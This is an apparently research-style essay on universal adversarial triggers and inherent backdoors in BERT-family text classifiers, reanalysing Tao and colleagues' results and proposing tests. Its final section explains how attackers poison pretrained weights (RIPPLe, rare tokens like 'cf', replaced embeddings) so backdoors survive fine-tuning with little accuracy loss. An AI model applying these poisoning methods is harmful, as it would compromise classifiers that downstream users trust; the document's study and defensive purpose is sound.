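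Tao and colleagues give an exact rate for only one classifier, ALBERT on IMDB. They report the others in bar charts and verbal descriptions, so most entries in this table are bounds.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Search | Trigger size | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | ALBERT | PICCOLO | 1 word | 84.78% |
| IMDB | DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | PICCOLO | 10 words or fewer for most | above 80% for most |
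| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa | PICCOLO | 4 words | above 94% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | ALBERT, XLNet | PICCOLO | 10 words or fewer for most | above 80% for most |
| AG News, universal | DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT | PICCOLO | 2 to 6 words | above 90% |
| AG News, label-specific | the same four | PICCOLO | 2 to 6 words | above 90% |
| IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes | all five | DBS | 10, fixed | above 80% |
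| AG News, both types | all four | DBS | 10, fixed | above 92% |

The word "most" in the table comes from the appendix, where Tao and colleagues describe PICCOLO's triggers on the two film datasets. In the main text, they write that *all* 14 classifiers had a trigger of at most ten words with an ASR above 80%. Presumably at least one of the ten triggers in the appendix fell short of 80%. ALBERT's trigger on IMDB did not, and three on Rotten Tomatoes were above 94%, so it must belong to one of the other six classifiers.

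The 2022 version of Tao and colleagues' paper suggests how "all" and "most" can both be right. It also gives the DBS results, which are above 80% on both film datasets, so a classifier on which PICCOLO fell short could still have a ten-word trigger from DBS. The 2024 version keeps both words but omits the DBS results, so someone reading only that version cannot reconcile the two.

Ten words is also a generous limit for a study that compares inherent triggers with planted ones, because the planted word triggers that Tao and colleagues give as examples range from two words ("cf" and "bb") to nine. The four-word triggers on Rotten Tomatoes are shorter than all the planted phrases and sentences but twice as long as the two-word trigger.

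### What an ASR of 84.78% means

Tao and colleagues define the ASR of a universal trigger as the share of the whole test set that the model misclassifies to the target label, but they can't have measured exactly that. Samples that already have the target label can't be misclassified to it, so the ASR could be at most 50% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and at most 75% on AG News, which has four equal classes. The reported rates are well above both limits.

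They must therefore have counted either every text that ends up with the target label or only texts from the other classes. The appendix mentions "the whole test set", which suggests the first. But the appendix doesn't separate universal from label-specific triggers on film reviews, and for label-specific triggers the study counts only texts from the victim class. Neither version of the paper specifies which texts they counted.

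The difference is considerable for ALBERT on IMDB, where 84.78% of the 25,000 test reviews is 21,195. Half the test set, or 12,500 reviews, belongs to the target class. If all of these keep their label, the other 8,695 successes come from the 12,500 reviews of the opposite class, a rate of 69.6%. This is a minimum, because if any target-class reviews get the wrong label, more of the successes must come from the opposite class.

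Some of those 8,695 reviews would have had the target label without any trigger. This classifier's clean accuracy is 89.2%, according to TextAttack, so if its mistakes fall evenly on the two classes, it already mislabels about 11% of each. The single trigger word then raises the share of opposite-class reviews with the target label from about 11% to about 70%, a rise of 59 percentage points. If Tao and colleagues counted only the opposite class, the share rises to about 85%, a rise of 74 points. Either way, the classifier is unsafe where strangers can write the input.

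The same conversion applies to the other universal triggers:

| Reported ASR | Share of test set in target class | Minimum ASR on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, film reviews | 50% | 60% |
| 84.78%, ALBERT on IMDB | 50% | 69.6% |
| 94%, Rotten Tomatoes | 50% | 88% |
| 90%, AG News | 25% | 86.7% |
| 92%, AG News with DBS | 25% | 89.3% |

The AG News rates are the most reliable, because only a quarter of the stories already have the target label. Mistakes on clean text also matter less there, since TextAttack reports 94.7% accuracy for its ALBERT classifier for AG News, which means an average topic receives only about 2% of the stories from the other three by mistake. The label-specific rates on AG News need no conversion, because the victim class never overlaps with the target class. For those triggers, the rates above 90% with two to six words are the least ambiguous text result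 in the study.

The 90% rate for "tomatoes" is harder to trace, because Tao and colleagues don't name the classifier. In the appendix, they single out a one-word trigger with an ASR of 84.78% as showing a "very vulnerable" model. A one-word trigger at 90% on another classifier would have been a better example, so the 90% may be this figure rounded up. For the effect of a single word, 84.78% is the safer number, because it comes with a named classifier and dataset.

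### Why the results do not rank the architectures

One word was enough to control ALBERT on IMDB, but the table doesn't establish that ALBERT is the weakest architecture overall. On Rotten Tomatoes, Tao and colleagues single out DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa. ALBERT's trigger there may have been longer or less successful, but they don't specify which.

Even exact figures for all 14 would not be enough to rank them, because trigger size and ASR vary together. ALBERT reached 84.78% with one word and BERT reached 94% or more with four, but BERT might also reach 85% with one word, and ALBERT might reach 99% with four. To compare them, a tester would have to fix either the number of words or the success rate and compare the other. PICCOLO fixes neither. DBS fixes the number at ten words, but nearly every classifier does badly at that size, so its results do little to distinguish them.

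There is also only one classifier for each combination of architecture and dataset. Fine-tuning is partly random, for example in the order of the training texts, so two copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data can end up with somewhat different weaknesses. One copy of each is therefore not enough to tell whether a difference between ALBERT and BERT comes from the architecture or the training run.

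Some weaknesses carry over from one architecture to another. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) built triggers against an LSTM that classifies single sentences from film reviews in the SST dataset. The same triggers cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier for the same task by 14 percentage points on positive sentences and 51 on negative ones. Triggers built against BERT cut the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points, respectively. An attacker without access to a classifier's weights could therefore search for damaging triggers on a different model, though how much damage they would do would be hard to predict.

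### Longer texts, and the choice of target

The datasets differ in text length as well as subject. Tao and colleagues add "compelling refreshing refreshing" to a 29-word Rotten Tomatoes review, so the trigger makes up 3 of the resulting 32 words, or 9%. IMDB reviews are often hundreds of words long. Other things being equal, a trigger should be less likely to outweigh a long review than a short one.

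The length of the IMDB reviews in the experiment depends on where the software cut them off, and the appendix doesn't give the limit that Tao and colleagues used. TextAttack fine-tuned its ALBERT classifier for IMDB on texts of at most 128 tokens. With the same limit at test time, a one-token trigger would be less than 1% of a full-length input. With BERT's usual limit of 512 tokens, it would be about 0.2%. TextAttack also used a 128-token limit for its Rotten Tomatoes classifier, but the limit matters little there because those texts are single sentences, which rarely come close to it.

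Yet the study's shortest trigger is for a dataset with long texts. The word may be exceptionally strong, the randomly chosen target may have been the easier of the two, or a success rate of 85% may take fewer words to reach than one of 94%. Song and colleagues also found that triggers built for short texts can still work on longer ones. Triggers they had built for single sentences from SST cut the accuracy of an IMDB classifier by 29 points on positive reviews and 18 on negative ones. The IMDB classifier was also an LSTM but had different training data, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length either. A tester could do that by keeping the classifier and the trigger the same and shortening the texts.

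Which class a trigger attacks can matter as much as a few extra words. Song and colleagues used Wallace and colleagues' search to find eight-word triggers for the same LSTM. The triggers cut accuracy from 89.0% to 15.5% on positive sentences and from 82.6% to 2.9% on negative ones. On a three-label task, where a classifier judges how one sentence relates to another, eight words cut accuracy to zero on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, but only to 23% on contradictions.

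Only one target label was tested per dataset, so a film-review classifier that was hard to push towards "negative" could still be easy to push towards "positive". A user concerned about a particular mistake, such as spam passing as legitimate mail, would have to test for it.

### How success grows with the number of words

Older experiments give a few points on the curve. The most useful come from Song and colleagues, whose method produces triggers that read more like ordinary English. On negative sentences, their LSTM behaved as follows:

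| Trigger | Words | Negative sentences labelled "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.4% |
| "combined energy efficiency" | 3 | 80.0% |
| "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" | 8 | 91.5% |

The first three words add about 63 percentage points, and the next five add only 11. Wallace and colleagues' triggers show a similar pattern on positive sentences, with 54% mislabelled after one word and 87% after ten. Diminishing returns make sense because a trigger first changes the labels of the texts the classifier was least certain about, which leaves the hardest ones.

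The number of trigger words needed therefore depends heavily on the target success rate. In Song and colleagues' example, three words are enough for 80%, but 90% may take more than twice as many. Tao and colleagues summarize their results as "above 80% with at most ten words", which sets one threshold for success rate and one for trigger size, so a very weak classifier and a moderately weak one can both meet them.

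How well a trigger of a given length works also depends on which words the search may use. Song and colleagues excluded sentiment words, and their method also gives up some success for readability. With eight words, it made the classifier mislabel 91.5% of the negative sentences, compared with 97.2% for the older search, which does not favour readable triggers. Allowing sentiment words makes short triggers much stronger. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, ran the search of Wallace and colleagues on the same dataset with sentiment words allowed, and the trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless" made the classifier mislabel 91% of positive sentences. The best-known three-word trigger without sentiment words, "zoning tapping fiennes", reached 71% in the original experiment. The two tests used different trained copies of the classifier, so the gap is approximate,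 but it is about as large as the gain that Wallace and colleagues got from several extra words.

Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried some triggers that need no real search, which makes their results especially helpful for judging a short trigger:

| Trigger added to positive sentences | How they chose it | Labelled "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 9.0% |
| "bad bad bad" | by hand | 62.2% |
| "bad, much, characters" | frequent words in negative reviews | 61.9% |
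| "pointless sooooo lifeless" | best of many random draws | 88.7% |
| "sucks lifeless lifeless" | gradient search | 91.4% |

The optimised trigger adds 82 percentage points, but three obvious words, "bad bad bad", would have added 53. Random triggers come close to those found by gradient search, because keeping the best of many random draws is also a search, though a less efficient one.

Tao and colleagues report no comparison with obvious words, although their search allowed sentiment words, as in "compelling refreshing refreshing". A 94% rate with four words would be much more striking if four obvious words reached 30% than if they reached 85%.

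For a planted backdoor, the effect of trigger length depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) tested trigger sentences of 5, 10 and 15 words, planted by adding altered reviews to the training data. When the altered reviews made up 2% of the data or less, the 15-word trigger worked best and the five-word trigger worst. Above 2%, all three worked more than 96% of the time, with little difference between them. An attacker who controls the training data can therefore make up for a short trigger with more poisoned examples, while someone searching a finished model has to use the strongest short trigger that already exists.

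### Whether other classifiers are the same

Finding triggers in all 14 classifiers would be strong evidence about model hubs in general if the 14 were a random sample of the text classifiers on a hub. One could then be 95% confident that at least 81% of the classifiers there had such a trigger.

But one research group made all 14 classifiers with one toolkit, for research on attacks, so they are not a random sample. The training recipe also hardly varies. The three ALBERT classifiers, for example, all had five rounds of training at the same learning rate, with texts of at most 128 tokens. Classifiers with the same architecture also started from the same base model. A flaw in the common recipe could affect all 14 at once, which would make them closer to one observation than to 14.

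The tasks are also narrow. Two of the three datasets are film reviews, where a few strong words often decide the label. A classifier whose labels depend on the whole document, or one with dozens of labels, could need longer triggers, or shorter ones if some of its labels depend on a few telltale words.

The results apply directly to anyone who uses these particular models, which people still download. The model page for ALBERT on IMDB lists 814 downloads in one month. For other classifiers, the study is a good reason to expect a trigger of ten words or fewer, but a poor basis for guessing the exact number.

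### An experiment that would measure the curve

No published study appears to have measured the full relationship between trigger size and attack success rate on these 14 classifiers. The closest studies test a few trigger lengths on other models. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022), for example, tests triggers of three, five and eight tokens at the start, middle and end of a text, on a classifier that detects unfair clauses in terms of service. Song and colleagues also made triggers of three, five and eight words.

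A fuller version would go like this:

1. Take one classifier and one target label.
2. Try every token in the vocabulary as a one-token trigger, which fixes the first point on the curve exactly for the sample texts.
3. For each size from two to ten, run the search at least five times from different starting words.
4. Choose the best trigger of each size on a second set of texts, and measure it on a third.
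5. Count only texts outside the target class, and report how many already had the target label without a trigger.
6. At every size, also test random words and obvious ones, such as "bad" repeated.
7. Repeat for every target label and, on AG News, for every pair of classes.

Each film classifier has two targets, and each AG News classifier has four universal targets and twelve pairs. That makes 84 combinations in all. Testing each with nine sizes and five starts requires 3,780 searches. At eight minutes each, the time DBS took in Li and colleagues' timing test, the searches would take about three weeks on one graphics card. PICCOLO, at an hour per search, would need about five months, so a tester would probably use DBS with a variable number of positions and check a few results with a slower method.

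Two more experiments would separate causes that are confounded in the existing results. To compare architectures, a tester would fine-tune several copies of each on the same data and check whether the architectures differ more than copies of the same architecture do. To isolate the effect of text length, the tester would cut the same IMDB reviews to 30, 60 and 120 tokens and test the same triggers on each version.

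The curves would also help testers check the search. Adding one neutral word to a good three-word trigger should usually preserve most of its effect, so the best four-word trigger should be at least about as strong as the best three-word one. If the measured ASR drops sharply from three words to four, the four-word search most likely got stuck, and the tester should run it again before drawing any conclusion about the classifier.

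## Where the triggers come from and when they count as faults

A high attack success rate (ASR) is only a problem if the resulting labels are wrong. A classifier should treat praise as evidence of a positive review, so when Tao and colleagues change a negative review's label to positive by adding "compelling refreshing refreshing", the new label might be partly justified. If enough people also judged the altered review to be positive, the trigger would not be a backdoor even under the study's own definition.

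Tao and colleagues report no test in which people labelled the triggered reviews. This omission matters little for the review they print, which is plainly negative, but many film reviews are milder or shorter, and the reported success rates give them equal weight.

Other triggers are harder to count as faults. Arockiaraj and colleagues looked for triggers that read like natural phrases, and one result was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". They put it in front of a sentence that calls a film "as surreal as a dream and as detailed as a photograph". A reader could reasonably take the opening phrase as the reviewer's verdict, so the right label is unclear. The three-word phrase is also well within a ten-word limit.

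"Tomatoes" is a much clearer case. The word expresses no opinion, and a reader who saw it after "mood piece" would probably suspect a typing error and read on. It does have unflattering associations in film writing. The review site Rotten Tomatoes is named after what audiences supposedly throw at bad performers, and *Attack of the Killer Tomatoes!* is a famously silly film. These associations might explain why a classifier connects the word with negative reviews, but they aren't evidence about the film under review, so the changed label is a mistake wherever the connection came from.

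### Telling a fault from ordinary evidence

A tester can separate the two cases with a few extra measurements, the simplest of which uses control words. If the trigger is made of praise, the tester also needs to compare it with ordinary praise. In the experiments of Arockiaraj and colleagues, a classifier labelled 10.7% of negative sentences as positive without a trigger. Adding "good, funny, comedy", three frequent words from positive reviews, raised this to 55.8%, and the best trigger from a gradient search, "vividly thought-provoking captivating", raised it to 90.7%. Everyday words therefore account for about 45 of the 80 percentage points that the best trigger added.

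That comparison makes the classifier look a little worse than it is, because "captivating" is stronger praise than "good". The comparison words should be as strong as the trigger, and people should judge their strength, for example by rating single words on a scale. Matching words by the classifier's own scores would hide the fault, because it would pair one word the classifier overrates with another.

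The most direct check is to have people relabel the triggered texts. Each person should see only one version of a review, with or without the trigger, and label it without knowing the purpose of the test. Asking whether people notice the trigger is a different test, because a person can notice it and still be sure of the label. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* measured how quickly and accurately people spotted triggers of different lengths and positions, which is useful for judging stealth.

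A trigger's position can also help show whether it is a fault. "Refreshing" means much the same at the start of a review as at the end, so it should affect the classifier similarly in both places. Tao and colleagues inserted their triggers at a fixed location, so their results don't show how the triggers would work elsewhere. A trigger that works only at the start probably exploits a quirk of the model, but one that works everywhere may still be a fault, as "tomatoes" would be.

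When the trigger is praise, a tester can also negate it. If "neither compelling nor refreshing" pushes negative reviews towards "positive" almost as strongly as the trigger does, the classifier is responding to the words rather than the meaning of the phrase.

Here is how the comparison might look for a three-word trigger made of praise. All the numbers are invented.

| Words added to negative reviews | Classifier says "positive" | People say "positive" |
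|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% |
| Three random neutral words | 14% | 4% |
| Three praise words of equal strength | 62% | 12% |
| The trigger | 88% | 13% |

The trigger raises the share of reviews that the classifier calls positive by 78 percentage points. Inserting any three words accounts for 4 of those points, praise in general for 48, and these particular words for the remaining 26. People also respond to the praise, but far less. With the trigger inserted, the classifier calls 88% of the reviews positive and people call 13% positive, so they disagree on at least 75% of the reviews.

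In this example, the classifier has a broad vulnerability to praise and a narrower one to the trigger's exact words. Blocking the trigger would leave the broad vulnerability in place, and an attacker could still reach an ASR of 62% with synonyms. If people had instead called 80% of the triggered reviews positive, the minimum disagreement between them and the classifier would fall to 8%, and most of the ASR could come from the trigger actually changing the reviews' meaning.

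### How a word becomes a shortcut

A classifier learns from examples, so it can learn to rely on any word that appears more often with one label than another. If most training reviews that mention tomatoes are negative, treating "tomatoes" as a sign of a negative review lowers the training loss. Researchers call this a shortcut, or a spurious correlation if the connection has nothing to do with the task.

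*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which such a correlation can arise. The label can produce the word, as when reviewers who dislike a film write "2/10" in the text. A hidden common cause can produce both, as when a badly made film series gets low ratings and its characters' names fill the reviews. Or the people who assemble the dataset can create the correlation by keeping some texts and dropping others. The correlation with "tomatoes" could have arisen in any of these ways.

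They then built each kind of correlation into three datasets, including AG News, and reversed it in the test data. For the first kind, they inserted a word that matched the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data, 90% in the other half, and never in the test data. In all nine combinations of correlation and dataset, a classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points lower on the reversed data than one trained to ignore unstable correlations. Ordinarily trained classifiers evidently learn each kind of shortcut. But these shortcuts were far more common than a word like "tomatoes" could be, and Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a fixed DistilBERT, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about a fully fine-tuned classifier.

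The best evidence that real triggers are shortcuts comes from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote the second sentences to order, and "nobody" is a quick way to contradict a description of someone doing something. Wallace and colleagues scored every word in these sentences by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

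$$\text{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class}) = \log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}.$$

The score is zero if a word is equally common in every class and rises as the word becomes concentrated in one. All ten trigger words listed for "contradiction" ranked in the top 3% for that label, and "nobody" ranked first. High-scoring words taken straight from the data, without any search, also worked as triggers. Adding "no" to the second sentence cut one model's accuracy on "follows" pairs from 89.5% to 2.3%, and adding "tv" instead cut it to 1.5%.

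Word statistics can also supply triggers outside SNLI. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* chose words using a version of PMI that gives more weight to common words. These words fooled a classifier of contract clauses, though less often than triggers found by search. An attacker who has the training data may therefore not need the model.

Not all triggers rank high by PMI. Among the triggers for "neither", "siblings" and "brothers" ranked near the top, but "adoptive" was only in the 27th percentile. The model probably treated "adoptive" like the other family words because their embeddings are close. If so, a word can become a trigger without being common in the training data, and counting words would miss it. On question answering, Wallace and colleagues found that associations between words and question types could not fully explain their triggers.

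This analysis did not cover film reviews, so the origin of the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is unknown. "Fiennes" is the surname of two well-known actors, and it may have appeared mainly in reviews of films that critics disliked.

### How few examples it takes

An experiment with actors' names shows this is plausible. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) took 24,862 IMDB reviews and replaced some of the names so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The labels stayed correct, and the altered reviews made up about 0.3% of the training set. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, and swapped names in the test reviews.

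| Name in the test review | Positive reviews labelled "negative" | Negative reviews labelled "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Original actor | 15.9% | 30.1% |
| Actor from negative reviews | 45.7% | 12.6% |
| Actor from positive reviews | 3.2% | 66.6% |

Changing one name roughly tripled the errors on positive reviews and doubled them on negative ones. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified every test review with the opposing name. The effect was noticeable even at 0.1%, or about 25 reviews per name. When a fifth of those reviews had the opposite label, accuracy with the opposing name still fell by 4 percentage points.

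Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a few attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text, responded to the actor's name and pushed directly towards a label. The most important head was in the last layer. When the researchers copied the activity that the "negative" actor's name produced in this part of the model into runs with a random name, they reproduced a little over half of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews. The name's effect was largely independent of the rest of the review.

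Plenty of ordinary words appear in 25 of IMDB's 25,000 training reviews, so chance alone could create many weak shortcuts of this kind. But the effect would probably be smaller in a normal classifier, because Eshuijs and colleagues cut each review down to two sentences around the name, which gave the name more weight. Their classifier was also right only 77% of the time on the original reviews.

### Are all single-word clues spurious?

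The dataset account explains both "tomatoes" and "refreshing", since a classifier can learn either from how often it appears with each label. It doesn't settle whether both are faults. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that they are. Their example is "amazing", which is more common in positive reviews but can also appear in sarcasm, in a negation or in a remark about something else. A competent reader wouldn't decide on that word alone, so a test of language understanding should use data in which no single word gives away the label. With two labels, that means

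$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every word $x_i$. On this view, any departure from 0.5 is spurious, and a classifier that turns positive at "refreshing" has failed to understand the review.

Real datasets depart from this ideal because of how people write and collect text. Gardner and colleagues model the process as a collector who starts with balanced data and discards some of it. If the collector drops a share $r$ of the negative texts that contain "amazing", the share of positive texts among those that remain with the word is

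$$\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

Dropping half of them gives 1/1.5, or 67%. Collecting ten times as much text the same way still gives 67% and only makes the bias easier to detect.

They propose a statistical test for finding such words. If a word appears $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of its appearances have a given label, then for two balanced labels

$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}} .$$

A large $z$ means that chance is an unlikely explanation. Because a dataset has thousands of words, some will look lopsided by accident, so the test has to be strict. With a 1% significance level shared across 28,000 words, which is about the size of SNLI's vocabulary, the cut-off is a $z$ of about 5. These invented examples show how the result depends on frequency:

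| Reviews containing the word | Share that are negative | $z$ | Above the cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3.2 | No |
| 50 | 70% | 2.8 | No |
| 500 | 70% | 8.9 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 54% | 5.7 | Yes |

PMI without a correction for rare words would rank the first row's word highest and the last row's lowest. The $z$ test ranks the last row's word above the first row's, and on SNLI it flagged ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "there".

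Gardner and colleagues then checked whether two public classifiers had learned these correlations. Both came from TextAttack, as did the 14 classifiers that Tao and colleagues studied. Gardner's team fed each classifier single words and compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ for a label against the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the high-scoring words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points. On RTE, a similar dataset with about a hundredth as much data, the difference was 2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the team acknowledges, so these figures may not reflect how the classifiers treat the same words in a sentence.

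The test can also miss correlations that matter. In the actor experiment, a name that appeared in about 25 reviews, 80% of them with one label, measurably changed the classifier's decisions, even though its $z$ would be only 3. A low $z$ for "tomatoes" in the IMDB data would therefore not rule out the dataset as the source of the trigger.

Other researchers use different criteria. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) counts a correlation as an artefact only if it is present in the training data but absent from an ideal sample of the task. "Refreshing" would probably not count, because people do use it more in positive reviews. "Tomatoes" would count if its link with negative reviews came from a few films that the dataset happened to include. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) instead widens the category, arguing that if single words count as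 spurious, some combinations of words should too. Taken far enough, this argument would make it hard to identify any legitimate evidence of sentiment.

Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" is helpful if the goal is just to sort film reviews accurately. People who download a sentiment classifier usually have that goal, so calling every sentiment word spurious is too strict for them. The argument does, however, explain what goes wrong with "compelling refreshing refreshing". The classifier should count these words as evidence, but they should not outweigh a whole sentence of complaint. Having people relabel the text measures this error without anyone having to decide which correlations are legitimate.

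### A correlation is not always a shortcut

A classifier doesn't necessarily rely on a word just because the word appears mostly under one label in the training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test for reliance by having a language model rewrite texts to remove a suspicious feature without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with that feature drops, they conclude that it was using the feature.

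On MNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, they found ten features that correlated with a label. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on only six, though both were trained on the same MNLI data. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, though it correlated very strongly with contradiction. The model and its earlier training affect which of the correlations in the data it relies on.

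Ravuru and Srivastava's results on film reviews seem to contradict the dataset account. They were able to test eight sentiment features on IMDB and five on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and found that BERT relied on none of them. Removing a feature changed the probability by less than one percentage point on average. They expected this because they regard sentiment words as part of what the task measures. Gardner and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view.

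The two findings can both be true because removing a word and adding one are different tests. A positive review usually has several signs of approval, and the rewritten version has to remain positive, so losing one word makes little difference. A trigger adds signs of approval to a review that had few or none. A classifier can easily pass the removal test and still misclassify a review when three words of praise are added. The sentiment experiment also used only one trained copy of one architecture, and it tested common sentiment words, so its results don't cover odd words such as "tomatoes".

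### Experiments on causes, using images

Tao and colleagues conclude that inherent backdoors come mainly from the training data, with smaller contributions from the architecture and the training procedure. They tested these causes only on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and not on text. The triggers were either patches of changed pixels or changes to an image's overall appearance, like those a photo filter makes.

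Triggers that worked on three models with different architectures were then tested on five others trained on the same photographs. Most worked more than 70% of the time. One filter-like trigger did worse on three of the models but still moved about half of the test images to the target label, far more than chance would. One test used a single pair of classes, dog and cat in the dataset's usual numbering. Image classifiers often confuse these two, so other pairs might have given lower rates.

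For the 2024 version of the study, they also trained three models on different random selections of 80% of the training images. They searched each model for a pixel trigger and tried it on all three:

| Trigger found on | ASR on model 0 | ASR on model 1 | ASR on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Model 1 | 85.9% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Model 2 | 81.6% | 80.9% | 93.1% |

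Triggers from one model succeeded 81% to 96% of the time on another, and all of them consisted mainly of blue pixels. The three models had clearly learned something in common. But each trained on a random 80% of the same data, so on average four-fifths of one model's training images were also in another's. The result shows that a trigger doesn't depend on a particular fifth of the data. Showing that the data causes the triggers would also require models trained on separate photographs of the same ten classes.

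How well a trigger worked on other models depended partly on their architecture. Triggers found on two models of one family, such as ResNet, generally worked better on other members of that family than on models outside it. The largest gap was between ResNet-50, which processes an image through layers of small local filters, and a vision transformer, which uses attention much as BERT does. A trigger found on the transformer worked 80.4% of the time on that model and 72.4% on ResNet-50, but triggers found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer.

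Tao and colleagues attribute this to the triggers' appearance. The transformer's trigger resembled the target class, while ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. This matters for the objection about praise because, if the same is true of text, the triggers that transfer best will be words that suggest the target label, such as "refreshing", and people are most likely to excuse those words. Strange words would be clearer faults but might work on fewer models.

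To test the effect of the training procedure, one model was retrained with one setting changed at a time. Reducing the batch size (the number of images processed before each update) from 256 to 128 or 64 lowered the triggers' success rates by about 20 percentage points, but they still worked about half the time or more. Changing the number of training rounds, the learning rate or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had little effect, while a different optimiser or learning-rate schedule weakened some triggers.

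These tests reused triggers from the first experiment without searching the retrained models for new ones. A drop of 20 points therefore means an old trigger fits the new model less well. The new model may have equally strong triggers of its own, so the result is no reason to expect that smaller batches make a classifier safer.

### Transfer between text models

Several experiments have tried triggers from one text classifier on another, and the results broadly agree with those on images. Wallace and colleagues searched for trigger words using two SNLI models together, then tried the words on a third model that represented words differently. "Nobody" cut the third model's accuracy on "follows" pairs from 90.9% to 0.5%. Averaged over the five best words, accuracy fell slightly more on the third model than on the two used in the search.

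*MINIMAL* (2021) found triggers without real data by first generating artificial inputs that a model strongly associates with each label. Its SNLI triggers transferred well between two very different architectures. Searching with only the second sentence of each pair worked as well as using both, which suggests the triggers exploit how people wrote those sentences.

All the models in these experiments were trained on the same dataset. The dataset account relies on this, but testing it would require models trained on different data. The closest to such a test is by Song and colleagues, who found that triggers built for one set of film reviews did moderate damage to a classifier trained on another. Tao and colleagues report that "tomatoes" works on both IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes reviews. If they used a separate classifier for each, the association probably comes from film reviewing in general,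 and an attacker could guess it without seeing either training set.

### What remains to be tried on text

No one appears to have repeated the experiments with 80% subsets, batch sizes or vision transformers on the study's text classifiers. No one has published a count of how often "tomatoes" appears with each label in the classifiers' training data either, though the IMDB reviews are public and the count would take minutes.

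A stronger test would remove the suspected cause. A tester could fine-tune several copies of BERT on the full IMDB training set and find a trigger word that works on all of them. The next step would be to delete every review that contains the word, fine-tune new copies on the rest, and fine-tune another group after deleting the same number of random reviews. There are three likely outcomes:

- If the trigger fails on the copies that never saw the word but still works on those with random deletions, the reviews that contained it were the cause.
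- If it works equally well on both groups, the association probably came from related words or from the base model's earlier training.
- If it fails but a new search finds an equally strong trigger, the data determined which word worked, while the weakness itself has a broader cause.

The last outcome seems quite likely, because a large dataset contains many words that appear slightly more often with one label than with others, and Wallace and colleagues found that repeated searches ended with similar losses. If so, cleaning the data one word at a time could not make a classifier safe.

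## Telling a planted backdoor from one that arose in training

Someone who finds a strong trigger in a downloaded classifier will want to know whether an attacker planted it or it arose by accident from the training data. An accidental trigger probably affects other classifiers trained on the same texts, while a planted one is a reason to distrust everything else from the same source. PICCOLO and DBS do well at telling the two apart in competitions, but both also found strong triggers in Tao and colleagues' 14 public classifiers, which are clean as far as anyone knows.

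### How an attacker makes a backdoor last

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to fine-tune a classifier on texts that contain the trigger and carry the wrong label. If the attacker publishes a base model instead, each victim will fine-tune it on other data, which may overwrite the backdoor. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) shows how an attacker can prevent this.

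Let $L_P$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when texts with the trigger get the target label, and let $L_{FT}$ be the loss that the victim minimises in fine-tuning. If the weights are $\theta$ and the victim takes one training step with learning rate $\eta$, the attacker's loss changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla L_{FT}(\theta).$$

Suppose the gradients of the attacker's and victim's losses are (1, 0) and (−2, 1), and the learning rate is 0.01. Their dot product is −2, so one step of the victim's training raises the attacker's loss by about 0.02 and slightly weakens the backdoor. If the product were positive, the victim's training would strengthen the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues' method, RIPPLe, penalises negative products while the attacker prepares the weights. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data, because a dataset for a similar task gives a good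 enough estimate of the victim's gradient.

The choice of trigger also helps the backdoor survive fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues used rare strings such as "cf", "mn" and "bb", and fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a token that almost never appears in the victim's data. In a variant of the attack, they first replaced the embeddings of these strings with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class. If the target class of a sentiment classifier is "positive", "cf" then starts out with an embedding similar to those of words like "great".

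They tested the attack on BERT, with SST-2 as the victim's data and "positive" as the target label. In the rows below, the attacker had only IMDB reviews to work with:

| Weights that the victim fine-tuned | Negative sentences with a trigger labelled "positive" | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 4.2% | 92.9% |
| Plain poisoning | 14.5% | 83.1% |
| RIPPLe | 99.8% | 92.7% |
| RIPPLe with replaced embeddings | 100% | 92.2% |

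Plain poisoning did badly here, but it reached 100% when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews, or the victim's own dataset. So even a crude backdoor can survive fine-tuning. The main advantages of the more careful versions are that they survive more reliably and reduce accuracy less, which gives the victim less reason to be suspicious.

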